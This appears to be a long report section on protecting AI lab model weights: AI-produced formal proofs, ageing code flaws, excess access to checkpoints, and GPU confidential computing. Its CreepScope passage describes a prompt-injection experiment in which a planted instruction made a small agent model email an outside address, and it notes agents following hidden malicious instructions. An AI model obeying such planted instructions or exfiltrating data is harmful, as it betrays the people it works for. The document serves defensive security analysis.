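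Model weights are hard to steal through a slow channel because they are so large. An attacker with a hidden channel that leaks 1,000 bits a second could steal a 2,048-bit encryption key in about two seconds, but would need roughly 250 years to steal a one-terabyte model. Controls on outbound data can therefore protect weights even if they are imperfect, provided they reliably block the fast routes. They are much less effective at protecting a lab's research ideas, which may fit on a few pages.

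### AI-written proofs and translated code

The helicopter's engineers left most of its software unverified because proofs took so much work. Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make proofs easier to produce, in *Prediction*. Language models often make things up, but this does little harm in a proof because a small checking program rejects any invalid step and the model tries again.

Within a year, Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem had done this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests cover only the inputs that are tried. Claude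 turned them into precise statements and proved those statements for every input up to 64 megabytes.

Anthropic's formal verification of existing software with AI took about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No team of human experts could have written that much proof in a reasonable time. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

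The libraries' proofs establish much less than seL4's, so AI has not repeated seL4's 20 person-years of work 123 times over. Researchers proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires, and later that it keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for the libraries, Claude proved that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The result applies to 239 entry points, running in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

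A lab would still want these proofs, since attackers often break in through memory errors. But a program can send a checkpoint to the wrong person without crashing. The missing checks in the Linux kernel were faults of this kind, which a no-crash proof wouldn't have revealed. A one-terabyte checkpoint is also more than 15,000 times larger than the biggest input the proofs cover, so a similar proof for the code that loads checkpoints wouldn't apply to the files a lab most wants to protect. Nor does a proof about a library cover the program that calls it, the graphics chips, or an employee with a valid password.

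Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and describing the system accurately. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this work staying hard. Still, the X server trial ran into the same problem twenty years earlier. The tools found where to put the checks, but people had to supply the list of operations.

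Program size also remains a constraint on formal verification. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as less risky targets. The monitor in a design like OpenSSH's is far below that limit, but the software for a frontier training run is likely far above it. Proofs that take little effort therefore help most where engineers have already separated out a small trusted part.

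AI can also translate old code into a safer language. In 2024, DARPA announced TRACTOR, a program to automate translating C into Rust. The Linux kernel and OpenSSH are written mainly in C, and Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors. Even a perfect translation would keep the original program's design, including flaws such as letting every researcher read the checkpoint folder.

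## Measurements of ageing code and unfixed flaws

A lab that can't prove or translate all of its old code has to decide how much of it to worry about. Studies of widely used programs mostly find that flaws in a piece of code become rarer over the years, provided people keep looking for them and change the code only to fix them. Under those conditions, age alone is not a reason to attend to the oldest systems first.

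### Flaws in old code

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea* (2004) could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, in which case patching would hardly improve it. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by studying OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They took the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and searched fifteen versions of the source code by hand to see when each had entered. The first version already contained 87 of them, or 62 percent. It also supplied 61 percent of the code in the last version, so old code had roughly its share of the flaws.

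Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that were found had gone undetected for at least 2.6 years, and the one statistical model that fitted the data implied that about a third were still undiscovered at the end. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking, so waning interest could explain some of the drop. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD count to 22 years and 263 flaws in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. Both programs became safer, although their current developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier developers had.

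*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger study, covering 5,914 flaws from eleven open-source projects, including Linux and Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser. It estimated each flaw's age from its fix and the project's version history. In a check on 1,171 flaws whose origin was known, this method overestimated the average age by about four months. The average flaw was in the code for 4.1 years (1,501 days) before it was fixed. Averages ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

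The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, like the decay of radioactive atoms. If flaws last *m* years on average and nobody adds new ones, the fraction left after *t* years is:

*e*^(−*t*/*m*)

| Time since the last new flaw | Left if flaws last 2.5 years on average | Left if flaws last 4.1 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 78% |
| 2 years | 45% | 61% |
| 5 years | 14% | 30% |
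| 10 years | 2% | 9% |

Under this distribution, a ten-year-old flaw is as likely to be fixed in the coming year as a month-old one. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, the chance is about 22 percent. The data include only flaws that somebody eventually fixed, so the true fraction left unfixed is probably higher.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. They thought developers were probably adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them while the code as a whole grew older. If developers had instead been clearing out old flaws faster than they added new ones, the shape of the age distribution should have changed, and it didn't. In some projects, however, the age of flaws rose more slowly than the age of the code, which suggests that the oldest parts had matured.

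Searching a program once isn't enough to reach that point. Two of the longest-lived flaws were in Linux's USB drivers. A fuzzing tool found them after more than 13 years, although an earlier round of fuzzing had already found a batch of flaws in the same drivers.

### Writing only the new code safely

If old flaws gradually disappear, a team can reduce its security debt by no longer adding to it. Around 2019, Google's Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages, such as Rust, while leaving most of the old code alone except to fix bugs. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. The number of memory errors also fell, so their share didn't drop just because other flaws increased. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share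 was below 20 percent by 2025.

Google ran a simulation to explain this. The simulated program doubles in size every six years, flaws last 2.5 years on average, and programmers take ten years to switch their new work to memory-safe languages. At the end, the program has more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory errors, because the unsafe code is older. With an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, it has 3.4 times as many.

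Android had about five million lines of Rust by 2025, and engineers had found one potential memory flaw in them, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. This gap of several thousandfold seems far too large to explain by the weakness of a rate based on one flaw, or by the shorter time people have had to search the Rust code. Vander Stoep also found that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google has promoted Rust heavily, and its engineers may have picked it for easier jobs, though many of the same people wrote both kinds of code.

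A lab could copy this approach for memory errors, but it might work more slowly there. Flaws in Android and Linux become rarer because many people look for them and report what they find. Few people outside a lab see its internal tools, so a flaw in one may remain until an intruder looks for it. Researchers also rewrite their code often, which leaves less of it to mature. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers often introduced flaws while doing maintenance, so even careful upkeep has risks. Ageing also will not fix a checkpoint folder that everyone can read, because the folder works as its designers intended.

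### Flaws that people know about and leave open

Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) defines security debt as known flaws that have stayed open for more than a year. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the problem is getting worse. However, its sample is very large, with 1.6 million applications and 141 million raw findings.

By this definition, 82 percent of organizations had security debt, up from 74 percent a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* explains that a single old flaw is enough to put an organization in that group. A company with hundreds of programs would struggle to stay out of it. The share of applications with security debt, which rose from 42 to 49 percent, is more informative. Veracode attributes some of the growth to better testing, which finds flaws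 that companies had previously overlooked.

Organizations took 243 days to fix half of their flaws. Veracode found that 28 percent were still open after two years and 10 percent after five. If organizations had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 243 days, those figures would have been about 13 percent and less than 1 percent. Organizations evidently fix many flaws within months and then slow down, so a flaw that is still open after a year tends to stay open. Age may not cause the slowdown, since the remaining flaws were probably harder to fix or less urgent from the beginning. The survey also omits anything a scanner doesn't report, including most excess access.

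### What a late fix costs

A common argument against delaying security work is that a late fix costs ten or a hundred times as much as an early one. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this claim to a 1976 paper and a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm. His cost curve used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the era of punched cards. It rose about a hundredfold for large projects but was flatter for small ones. The original data points are no longer available, and it is unclear whether "cost" in some of them meant hours of work or money.

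Menzies and colleagues tested whether mistakes take longer to fix the later they are removed, using 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and the stages at which they introduced and removed each mistake. The researchers divided the time spent on each round of review or testing by the number of mistakes it removed. A mistake in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to resolve in the first review and 24 minutes in system testing. Most such differences were not statistically significant. The one clear increase was threefold, for planning mistakes that survived until unit testing.

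The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six and a median length of two months. All used the same disciplined development method, created by the employer of two of the researchers. The data also stop before delivery, while a lab would be retrofitting systems already in use. The study is good evidence against the hundredfold rule as a general law, but it doesn't show that retrofits are easy.

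Changing an architecture is usually harder than fixing a bug because it changes the intended design, and then everything people have built on it. Menzies and colleagues accept that late changes to a basic architecture may still be too expensive, and give the design of an aircraft carrier as an example. The ship's radar displays can change later if their connections to the rest of the ship are well defined. In a million-line missile defense system, however, design changes took only about twice the effort of coding changes, which Boehm attributed to the team having dealt with architectural risks early.

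In the earlier example of a start-up with a one-in-ten chance of survival, waiting was cheaper unless adding the control late cost more than ten times as much as adding it early. In these 171 projects, fixing a bug late cost far less than ten times as much as fixing it early. Moving a checkpoint folder that dozens of programs read could fall on either side of that threshold, and none of these studies measured that kind of change.

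### Old habits in machine learning tools

Machine learning systems are especially prone to architectural debt. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* how this debt built up in their work at Google. A mature system might be at most 5 percent machine learning code, and the rest "glue code" that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. The glue code ties the system to the quirks of those packages, which makes them hard to replace.

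The paper also describes "undeclared consumers." If anyone can read a model's output, engineers elsewhere start to use it without telling the model's owners. The owners may then break programs they don't know about whenever they change the model. Access restrictions prevent this because each new user has to ask. The paper draws on experience with prediction systems that predate today's large language models, and it doesn't measure the debt. Still, a lab's shared checkpoint folder can easily gain undeclared consumers in the same way.

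The format of the checkpoint may be unsafe too. Researchers who use PyTorch, a popular framework for training models, have long saved them with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Opening a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code with all of the researcher's access. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the numbers and a description of how to read them. In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 began blocking arbitrary code in model files by default. This retrofit stopped some existing scripts from working until their owners edited them.

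Ray, a program that spreads Python jobs over many machines, had no login on the interface that accepts jobs, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the whole cluster. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it expected customers to run Ray only inside a trusted network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for months. Many scanning tools had left the problem out because of the dispute, so it could be missing from a company's count of known flaws. Keeping Ray behind a firewall stops outsiders but not an intruder who already controls a researcher's laptop. A login would help against such an intruder, but every script that submits jobs would then need a credential.

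Modern software also depends on long chains of small packages written by other people. If a lab uses package A directly, it can usually fix a flaw in A by installing a new version. If A relies on B, and B on C, a flaw in C is harder to fix, because installing a new version of C may break B. The lab must then wait for the maintainers of B and A to update their code, or change that code itself. Veracode found that organizations took 358 days to fix half of the flaws in outside code, almost four months longer than for flaws overall. Outside code accounted for 9 percent of all security debt but 66 percent of critical debt, which consists of old flaws that are both severe and easy to exploit.

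### AI and the interest rate on old flaws

AI makes it riskier to leave old flaws unfixed, because it helps attackers find them sooner. Suppose attackers would take four years on average to find a particular flaw, and its owner takes 243 days to fix it. The chance that they find it before it is fixed is about 15 percent. If AI cuts their average search to four months and the fix still takes 243 days, the chance rises to about 86 percent.

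Attackers were exploiting flaws faster even before AI could do much of the work. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI now speeds up discovery as well, and Claude has found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had extra starting access because of a setup error. Over the latest year in Veracode's data, the time to fix half of all flaws fell only from 252 days to 243.

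These figures come from different groups of flaws, so subtracting one from another wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how long flaws were exposed. Veracode also didn't measure how AI had affected its results. Still, it is fairly clear that a company that relied on its old flaws being tedious to find has lost much of that protection.

Defenders can use the same models, and if they search first, old code may become safe sooner than one would expect from the table above. A frontier lab is unusually well placed to do this because it has strong models and can let them read all of its code. It would still have to test each fix and sometimes interrupt a training run to install it. The models would also help less with a missing login or an open folder, because these problems are harder to fix than to find.

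## Measurements of excess access in machine learning research

Privilege creep happens through ordinary staffing changes, and a lab has to trace the excess access through several systems before it can count it.

At a hypothetical lab of 40 people, an administrator adds a new researcher, Lena, to the pretraining group, whose members can read the newest checkpoint in a storage bucket (a named container in the cloud). A year later she moves to the evaluation team. Her new manager adds her to the evaluation group that afternoon because she can't work without that access. Nobody removes her from the pretraining group, since she may still have to answer questions about her last training run.

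Evaluation staff can't open the checkpoint directly, but they can start jobs under a service account, an account for programs, that can read it. Anyone who controls what such a job does can make it copy the file. Lena's team also runs its notebooks under a shared service account, and somebody has saved that account's key in the code repository so that everyone's notebooks work. Before a deadline, Lena copies the checkpoint to a second bucket that is closer to her chips and that the whole research group can read. She now has four ways to read the checkpoint, though nobody decided that her new job required it.

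### Who can read one checkpoint

An account's effective access is everything it can reach by any route. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes how cloud permissions combine grants to users, groups and roles, and how unused permissions accumulate as an organization changes. A full count also has to include chained roles (such as those of Lena's evaluation jobs), stored credentials (such as the notebook key) and every copy of the file.

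| Route to the checkpoint | People who have it | People not counted above | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission granted to a named person | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Membership of the pretraining group | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Ability to start evaluation jobs | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Notebook key in the code repository | 22 | 8 | 27 |
| Copy in the second bucket | 30 | 5 | 32 |

Thirty-two of the lab's 40 employees can read the checkpoint, but an administrator who checks the permissions on the main bucket will find only 13 people and a few service accounts.

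Because of the overlaps, a partial clean-up achieves less than expected. Four of the 12 people in the pretraining group, including Lena, have moved to other teams. Removing them from the group leaves the total at 32, because all four can still read the copy.

To reduce the number, the lab also has to delete the copy, cancel the notebook key, withdraw the three individual grants, and then change the evaluation jobs to query a running model instead of opening the file. Only the eight people who currently work on pretraining would then have access. Several of these steps break something in use. Every notebook that relied on the shared key needs a new credential, and somebody has to rewrite the evaluation scripts.

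Real organizations have longer chains, because groups can contain other groups. *Identity data security by the numbers*, from the security company Lepide, reports that up to 83 percent of privileged accounts in its data had inherited their administrative rights through nested groups. Even counting privileged users can be hard, as the National Security Agency found when it tried to reduce how many it had.

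### Why research resists least privilege

Least privilege is easiest to apply when an employer can list what a job requires. A payroll clerk needs much the same records every month. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails at chemistry may look through three datasets and two old checkpoints before finding the one that matters, so nobody can list in advance what she will need. Teams also share whatever was expensive to make. If one team has spent $10 million training a checkpoint, others will want to start from it.

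Long jobs also make it riskier for engineers to limit access. Suppose a training job on 1,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, loses access to its data at midnight because a permission has expired, and nobody restores it until 9 a.m. The lab has paid $18,000 for idle chips, and the engineer who chose the expiry date will be criticized for it. An engineer who grants access to everything for a year will probably never face such criticism. A deadline makes broad access even more tempting.

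Organizations in other industries make the same choice. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security decision-makers, describes the usual compromise as "broad access first, cleanup later." Of those surveyed, 96 percent said people in their organization had access far beyond what their roles required.

### How much access goes unused

The best-known figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which found that people and programs used 1 percent of the permissions they held. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering the three largest cloud providers. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) used data from more than 150 organizations and found that over 90 percent of accounts used less than 5 percent of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security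 Risk Report* (2024) found that 209 million accounts used 2 percent of their permissions. The change from 1 to 2 percent could easily come from a different mix of customers.

These percentages are low partly because the cloud companies offer so many kinds of permission. They offered more than 40,000 in 2023, and over half of the accounts that Microsoft examined had all of them. Even an administrator whose work was varied enough to use 400 different permissions would score only 1 percent. Microsoft also found that more than 60 percent of accounts had used no permissions at all in 90 days, which is easier to act on.

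Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a newer study of business applications written with the data security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. It found that workers used 4 percent of their permissions over 90 days. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything at all, and those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. These figures can't all be averages over the same accounts, since 4 percent of workers using 17 percent each would give less than 1 percent. But they suggest that much of the unused access belongs to people who never open the application, and removing it should be easy.

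Oso counts a permission as used if the worker uses it once, so a worker who could read 1,000 documents and read one scores 100 percent. By a separate measure, workers opened 9 percent of the sensitive records they could reach. The second measure is more relevant to a lab, because a researcher who needs one checkpoint may be able to read fifty.

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analyzed program code instead of logs. They worked out which permissions 789 small cloud applications from public repositories needed and compared them with what the developers had granted. They found that 47.7 percent of the applications had more permissions than they needed. The average application had 419 permissions and needed fewer than two, but wildcards inflate the first figure. A developer who types an asterisk after the name of Amazon's storage service grants all 106 of its actions.

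Sharing one policy among all the functions in an application raised the ratio of excess to about 96, compared with 3.6 where each function had its own. Lena's notebook account has the same problem, because it must hold every permission that any of its users might need.

Programs now hold far more accounts than people do, but estimates of the ratio vary widely. Microsoft counted 10 machine accounts per person in 2023. In December 2025, Veza, which sells software for managing access, reported 17 from its customers' data. Palo Alto Networks reported 109 from its survey, of which 79 were AI agents. Excluding the agents leaves 30, still well above Veza's figure. Survey respondents may have been guessing, and Veza and Palo Alto Networks may define accounts differently, so the exact ratio is less certain than the fact that programs hold more accounts than people.

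Veza also found that 0.01 percent of machine accounts, or ten in 100,000, held 80 percent of all cloud permissions. A lab could therefore remove a lot of risk quickly by starting with its few most powerful accounts, though more jobs probably depend on these accounts than on others.

Apart from Yeboah-Duako and Datta, everyone who produced these figures sells products for securing access. Oso acknowledges that the companies in its sample already invest in such tools, so the typical company may have more excess access. None of the figures separates research labs from banks or hospitals.

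### What AI researchers have exposed

In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data through one link (*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*). The researchers had posted the link on GitHub, the code-sharing site, so that people could download image recognition models. It contained a token that let anyone with the link read, change and delete files across the whole storage account, although the token could have been limited to a single file for a short time.

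The account held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could also have added malicious code to them and reached anyone who downloaded them. Microsoft said no customer data was exposed, according to The Record's *Microsoft exposed terabytes of data*.

The token was first posted in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it to 2051. Perhaps the download had stopped working and a distant expiry date was the quickest way to prevent another interruption. Wiz reported the link in June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled the token two days later.

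An ordinary permissions review would have missed this link. The storage account looked private, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, kept no record of such tokens because the user's own browser created them. To cancel one, an administrator had to replace the key that signed it, which also broke every other link signed with that key. A lab that had issued hundreds of links with the same key would have to choose between leaving a bad one active and breaking them all.

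Wiz's *Exposure Report* (2025) looked for leaked credentials at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Of the companies with a GitHub presence (all but a few), 65 percent had leaked at least one secret that Wiz confirmed was genuine. Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners often skip, including old versions of code, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal projects. One leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply.

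A company counted toward the 65 percent if it had leaked even one key, and many of the leaked keys may have given access to very little. The figure therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of these firms had exposed their model weights. Even firms with a small presence on GitHub could have leaks. One firm with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members, while another with 60 repositories and 28 members had none.

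### Removing permissions that nobody seems to use

The obvious way to remove excess access is for an administrator to record requests for some months, withdraw every permission that an account did not use, and watch for refused requests. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe a tool for Amazon's cloud that proposes a trimmed policy for each role in under a minute. They tested the policies on requests they had kept back from the tool, and the policies allowed those too.

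In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) scored policies generated from access logs on two errors: over-privilege, which leaves people with access they don't use, and under-privilege, which stops them doing their jobs. Using 4.7 million logged events from Amazon's cloud, they built policies from one period and tested them on the period that followed. Because people change jobs, a test that shuffled the dates would let the method learn from someone's new job before they had started it.

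The main hazard is access that people need only rarely. If somebody uses a permission once a year on average, at random times, the chance that a 90-day log contains no use of it is:

*e*^(−90/365) ≈ 0.78

| Length of the log | No recorded use, if needed once a year | No recorded use, if needed four times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 78% | 37% |
| 180 days | 61% | 14% |
| 1 year | 37% | 2% |
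| 2 years | 14% | Under 0.1% |

Suppose a lab has 200 permissions that are each needed about once a year. Removing those that don't appear in a 90-day log will cut about 156 of them, and people will need about 99 of those within the next year. That is nearly two refusals a week, and they may come at bad moments, because people use such permissions for tasks like restoring a backup after a failure. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) claims that a company can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing." This is plausible for people who never open an application, but not for permissions needed once a year. Testing on held-back requests doesn't solve the problem either if the requests come from the same few months.

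A longer log captures more rare uses, but it also includes old uses that are no longer needed. With a two-year log, Lena would keep her pretraining access for two years after changing teams. Labs reorganize often, so no single log length will both remove her old access promptly and keep the access that the backup engineer rarely uses.

Two practices reduce the harm. One is to read the code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did, because it shows a program's rarely used branches even if they haven't run for a year. This works for stable programs but not for a notebook that a researcher hasn't written yet. The other is to make removal easy to undo. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* keeps the old policies and adds a narrower one, so that a request must satisfy both. If the new policy blocks something important, an administrator can withdraw it to restore the old access.

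Another weakness of logs is that they record use, not need, however long a period they cover. A researcher who downloads the full checkpoint every morning out of habit will appear to need it, so pruning will leave her access in place even if she could do the same work by querying a running model.

### Time limits, second approvers and narrow interfaces

Just-in-time access grants a permission only when somebody asks for it and withdraws it after a set time. In the invented lab after its clean-up, eight people have standing access to the checkpoint for a combined 70,080 hours a year. If each needs it for four hours a week, just-in-time access cuts this to 1,664 hours, or about 2 percent of the original total. A thief who steals one of their passwords at a random moment probably won't be able to open the file with it.

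It also makes pruning safer. An engineer who restores backups once a year can request the permission when she needs it, so a mistaken removal delays her work instead of stopping it. Long training runs need a different arrangement, in which the job's own account can keep access until the run ends while the researchers who started it have none.

Organizations manage only 39 percent of their privileged access in this way, according to a Palo Alto Networks survey. Some labs are moving toward it, and Anthropic has reported cutting standing access. Managers may overestimate their progress. In the same survey, 54 percent of top executives thought their organization was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61 percent of the staff doing the work disagreed.

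An attacker with a stolen account can also request access, and will get it if the system approves requests automatically. Two-person approval forces the attacker to deceive or compromise a second employee. It is also the best of these controls against a dishonest insider. But it takes two people's time, and colleagues who approve each other's requests forty times a day will soon stop reading them. It therefore suits rare and dangerous actions, such as copying a checkpoint out of its store, better than everyday work.

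Neither control helps much once someone has opened the file. A one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so a four-hour access window leaves enough time to copy it. A narrow interface like the one customers use avoids this problem. RAND judged that most uses of model weights don't require flexible read access, which suggests that a lab could move many people to such an interface without stopping their work. The interface would do little to protect the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, because many more people need to know it.

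### Accounts held by AI agents

AI agents have quickly become a large class of account holder. Respondents to Palo Alto Networks' survey expected the number of agents to grow by 85 percent over the next year, compared with 56 percent for human accounts. On average, they said 40 percent of their agents could already reach the organization's data. Nine in ten agreed that agents should operate under least privilege, but for any given type of agent, fewer than half had basic controls such as a way to revoke its credentials.

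By default, most companies let an agent inherit the permissions of the person it works for, according to Oso. Lena may never notice that she can still read the checkpoint through her old group, but an agent running under her account might use that access while trying every route to a file or following a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Cloud companies' own AI services can also have excess access. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18 percent of organizations, Amazon's AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions.

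Privilege creep can also happen within a single task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures it by counting the unneeded permissions an agent has at each step and adding up the counts. Suppose an agent must read a file, change a setting and send a message. If it gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission when first needed but never loses it, the total is three. If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero.

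Across 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, the averages for these three policies were 26, 13 and 0, compared with 117 for agents with full access. Yu and colleagues then gave a small open model, Qwen2 7B, a simple email task. After the model had sent the approved message, it received a planted instruction to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine attacked runs in which the permission to send remained active after the step that needed it, and in none of the three in which the permission had expired. The model completed its assigned task every time.

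The zero is a best case, because the researchers had told the system in advance which permission each step needed. Neither Lena nor an agent doing exploratory research has such a list, so a person or an automated system would have to judge each request as it came. An agent can easily request a new permission at every step, whereas a human researcher who had to do so would soon ask for a broad grant. But expiry doesn't prevent misuse while a permission is active, and an agent that needs the raw weights for a week-long experiment could send them out at any point in that week.

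## Chip lifetimes and the arrival of hardware security features

Permissions control which accounts can open a checkpoint, but once a job has loaded the weights, whoever administers the machine can usually read them from its memory. Preventing this requires circuits built into the processors. A lab can't add those circuits to chips it already owns, so this part of its security debt remains until it retires them.

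Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated, even from the machine's operator, while a program processes it. Engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### How a chip protects weights in use

Most AI work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA is the largest seller. Each group of GPUs takes its instructions from an ordinary processor, the host CPU. To use confidential computing, a lab stores its model weights encrypted and releases the key only to a machine that can prove what hardware and software it is running.

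The proof is attestation, a chip's signed statement of what it is and what it is running. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, where no software can read it. A verification service compares the GPU's statement, and a similar one from the host CPU, with known good values. If both match, the lab sends the decryption key. The weights then travel to the GPU encrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU decrypts them as they enter a region of its memory that the host can't read.

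An update can't fuse a key into a finished chip, and encrypting everything in software would be too slow. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured software encryption at about 14 gigabytes a second on one CPU core. The links between NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can carry 1,800 gigabytes a second for each GPU, so keeping up with them would take roughly 130 cores per GPU.

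| Chip | What it offers |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | No confidential computing |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | Attestation, a protected memory region and an encrypted path to the host CPU |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | The same, plus encrypted links among up to eight GPUs |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | One TEE across a whole rack of CPUs and GPUs |
| AMD MI455X | A built-in root of trust, a TEE and optional encryption on links among up to 72 GPUs |

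The H100 shows how far updates can improve the security of chips already sold. Its owners had to wait for software to use the new security circuits, and that software reached general release only in February 2024. A later update let eight H100s work inside one protected environment, but it required a newer driver, newer firmware (the chip's built-in software) and certain host CPUs. NVIDIA left the links between the GPUs unencrypted in this setup for speed, so customers who wanted fast encrypted links had to buy Blackwell GPUs.

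In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Vera Rubin was entering full production, with shipments due to start that fall. AMD offers similar security features on its MI455X. A lab that also rents chips designed by Google or Amazon depends on those companies' schedules too.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on the same eight B200 GPUs with confidential computing switched on and off. Switching it on slowed the answering of users' requests by only 1 to 3 percent with software they had tuned, but by 30 to 40 percent with some standard software.

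Much of the difference came from how a CPU hands work to a GPU. The CPU sends many small tasks, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, the software sent about 185 tasks for every step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the tasks. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection with no code changes, but a lab that made no changes could lose a third of its capacity.

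NVIDIA's tests on the B300 found losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both sources probably prefer low figures. But both describe the settings needed to reach those figures, which other engineers can check.

Training is slower because the GPUs constantly exchange results over the encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent on eight GPUs, and 24 percent with a more compact number format. If a training run uses $500 million of chip time, a 10 to 13 percent slowdown would add $50 million to $65 million.

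Those figures come from a single machine, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Network cards normally write data directly into GPU memory, but confidential computing blocked this on the machines in the test. The data would have to pass through the host CPU over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second, though a network card in such a machine can often handle 50. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect on training across machines, but it could easily exceed 13 percent. A newer standard for connecting devices would restore the direct path if the CPU, GPU and network card all supported it.

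Confidential computing also disables the detailed timing tools that engineers use to speed up their code, because those tools can leak information. NVIDIA provides a development mode that turns some of them back on. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews earlier H100 research that found swapping one model for another took longer with confidential computing on. This would slow down an evaluation team that tests many checkpoints.

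### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They recorded a server's encrypted memory traffic by placing a small device between the memory modules and their slots. The equipment cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

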